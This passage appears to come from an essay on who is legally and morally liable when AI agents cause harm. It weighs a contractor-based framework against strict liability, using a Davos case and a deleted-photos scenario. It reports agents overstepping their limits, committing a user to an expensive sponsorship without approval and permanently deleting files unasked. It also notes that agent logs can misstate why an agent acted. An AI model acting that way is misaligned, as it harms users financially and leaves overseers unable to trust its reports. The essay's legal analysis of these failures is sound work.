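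In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so the agent wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. But he had never approved anything so expensive. Yao would therefore hold the developer or deployer liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man would bear some of the loss if he had knowingly given it general authority to make payments.

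Yao would require developers to build in confirmation before risky steps, honest information about uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goals, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Confirmation alone would probably have been enough in the case of the deleted folder, because the user could have refused the permanent deletion, whichever component had chosen it.

The comparison with contractors has a serious weakness. A homeowner who leaves a builder to choose his own methods usually isn't liable for the builder's carelessness. One reason this seems fair is that the victim can sue the builder, but nobody can sue a software agent. Yao compares the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. If that is why the developer is liable, ordinary rules on negligence and defective products seem sufficient to establish liability, and the theory of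 plans mainly helps decide when the user isn't liable.

The contractor test may also give users the wrong incentives. A user who writes careful instructions for every step controls the means, and so takes on more liability than one who types "sort out my disk" and leaves the agent unsupervised. Yao could answer that a careless instruction is negligent, but the test doesn't imply this.

The classification also has a practical problem because it depends on the subgoals that the log records, and agents often depart from their stated plans, as Oota and colleagues found. If an agent wrote a plausible reason for a harmful step, the step could look like a means to the user's goal when something else had produced it. The developer or deployer also usually controls the log. Yao replies that courts should treat missing or unreliable logs as evidence against whoever was supposed to keep them. This deals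 with deliberate gaps but not with a complete log that misrepresents why the agent acted.

In 2014, the legal scholar David Vladeck suggested a simpler rule that would hold someone strictly liable for the harm that highly autonomous machines cause, without trying to find fault. This would probably compensate victims faster. Yao's approach is more useful when a user and a developer have both been careless, or when the loss is financial and product liability doesn't cover it. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual court decisions.

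### Who answers for the deleted folder

Suppose the deleted folder contained family photographs, the user had asked only for more disk space, and a company had sold her the agent in Germany after the new law took effect. The table gives the most likely answers for each wiring, assuming that nobody meant to destroy the photographs and that none of the systems is itself morally responsible.

| Wiring | Who is morally responsible | Who is liable for the defective product |
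|---|---|---|
| A: one model decides | Whoever let the agent delete files permanently without asking | The company, and the model's supplier if the model is defective |
| B: planner and executor | The same people, and anyone who kept results from reaching the planner | The company, and the planner's supplier if the planner is defective |
| C: scorer picks | The same people, and whoever decided what the scorer rewards | The company, and the scorer's supplier if the scorer is defective |
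| D: rule-based gate | Whoever wrote or approved the rule that substitutes a deletion | The company, if it supplied or approved the gate |
| E: person picks | The person at the console | Nobody, unless the software misled her |

The company is liable in the first three wirings only if the agent was defective. It could argue that deleting files is an obvious way to free space, so the user got what she asked for. The user would reply that people are entitled to expect such an agent not to delete their photographs, or at least to ask first. She has the better argument unless the company clearly warned her. If she turned off the confirmation step despite a warning, a court could reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault.

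The separate planner in wiring B adds a possible defendant without removing any. The company can't defend itself by saying that the planner chose the deletion, nor can the planner's supplier by saying that the executor carried it out. If the executor had the photographs in its context and deleted them anyway, that would be evidence of a second defect.

In wiring C, a company that trained the scorer to reduce the company's storage costs bears more of the blame than one whose scorer was merely inaccurate, because it put saving money ahead of its customer's files. The compensation would be the same, since it doesn't depend on how badly the company behaved.

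Wiring D shows that legal responsibility and agency can have different boundaries. Moving the gate from the company's product to another firm's server doesn't change what the agent did, but it can change who is liable. If the company supplied the gate or agreed to its use, the company is liable for the gate's defects. If someone else added the gate without the company's agreement and substantially changed the product before supplying it to the user, that person counts as the product's manufacturer. The company might also be liable if its own part of the agent was defective, for instance because that part carried out any deletion that reached it.

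Responsibility in wiring E depends on who is at the console. If the user is, she deleted her own photographs and has no claim unless the software misled her, for example by labelling the folder as temporary files. If a technician working for the company is, the company would usually be liable for her carelessness under ordinary negligence law. A technician who picks from a model's proposals is still responsible for her choice, but less so if every proposal was harmful and the software gave her no way to reject them all.

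If the technician can only press a stop button, she is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe. She may be to blame for missing a dangerous command that she had time to stop. But if the company has her watch 50 agents, each issuing a command every few seconds, she can't check them all, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.
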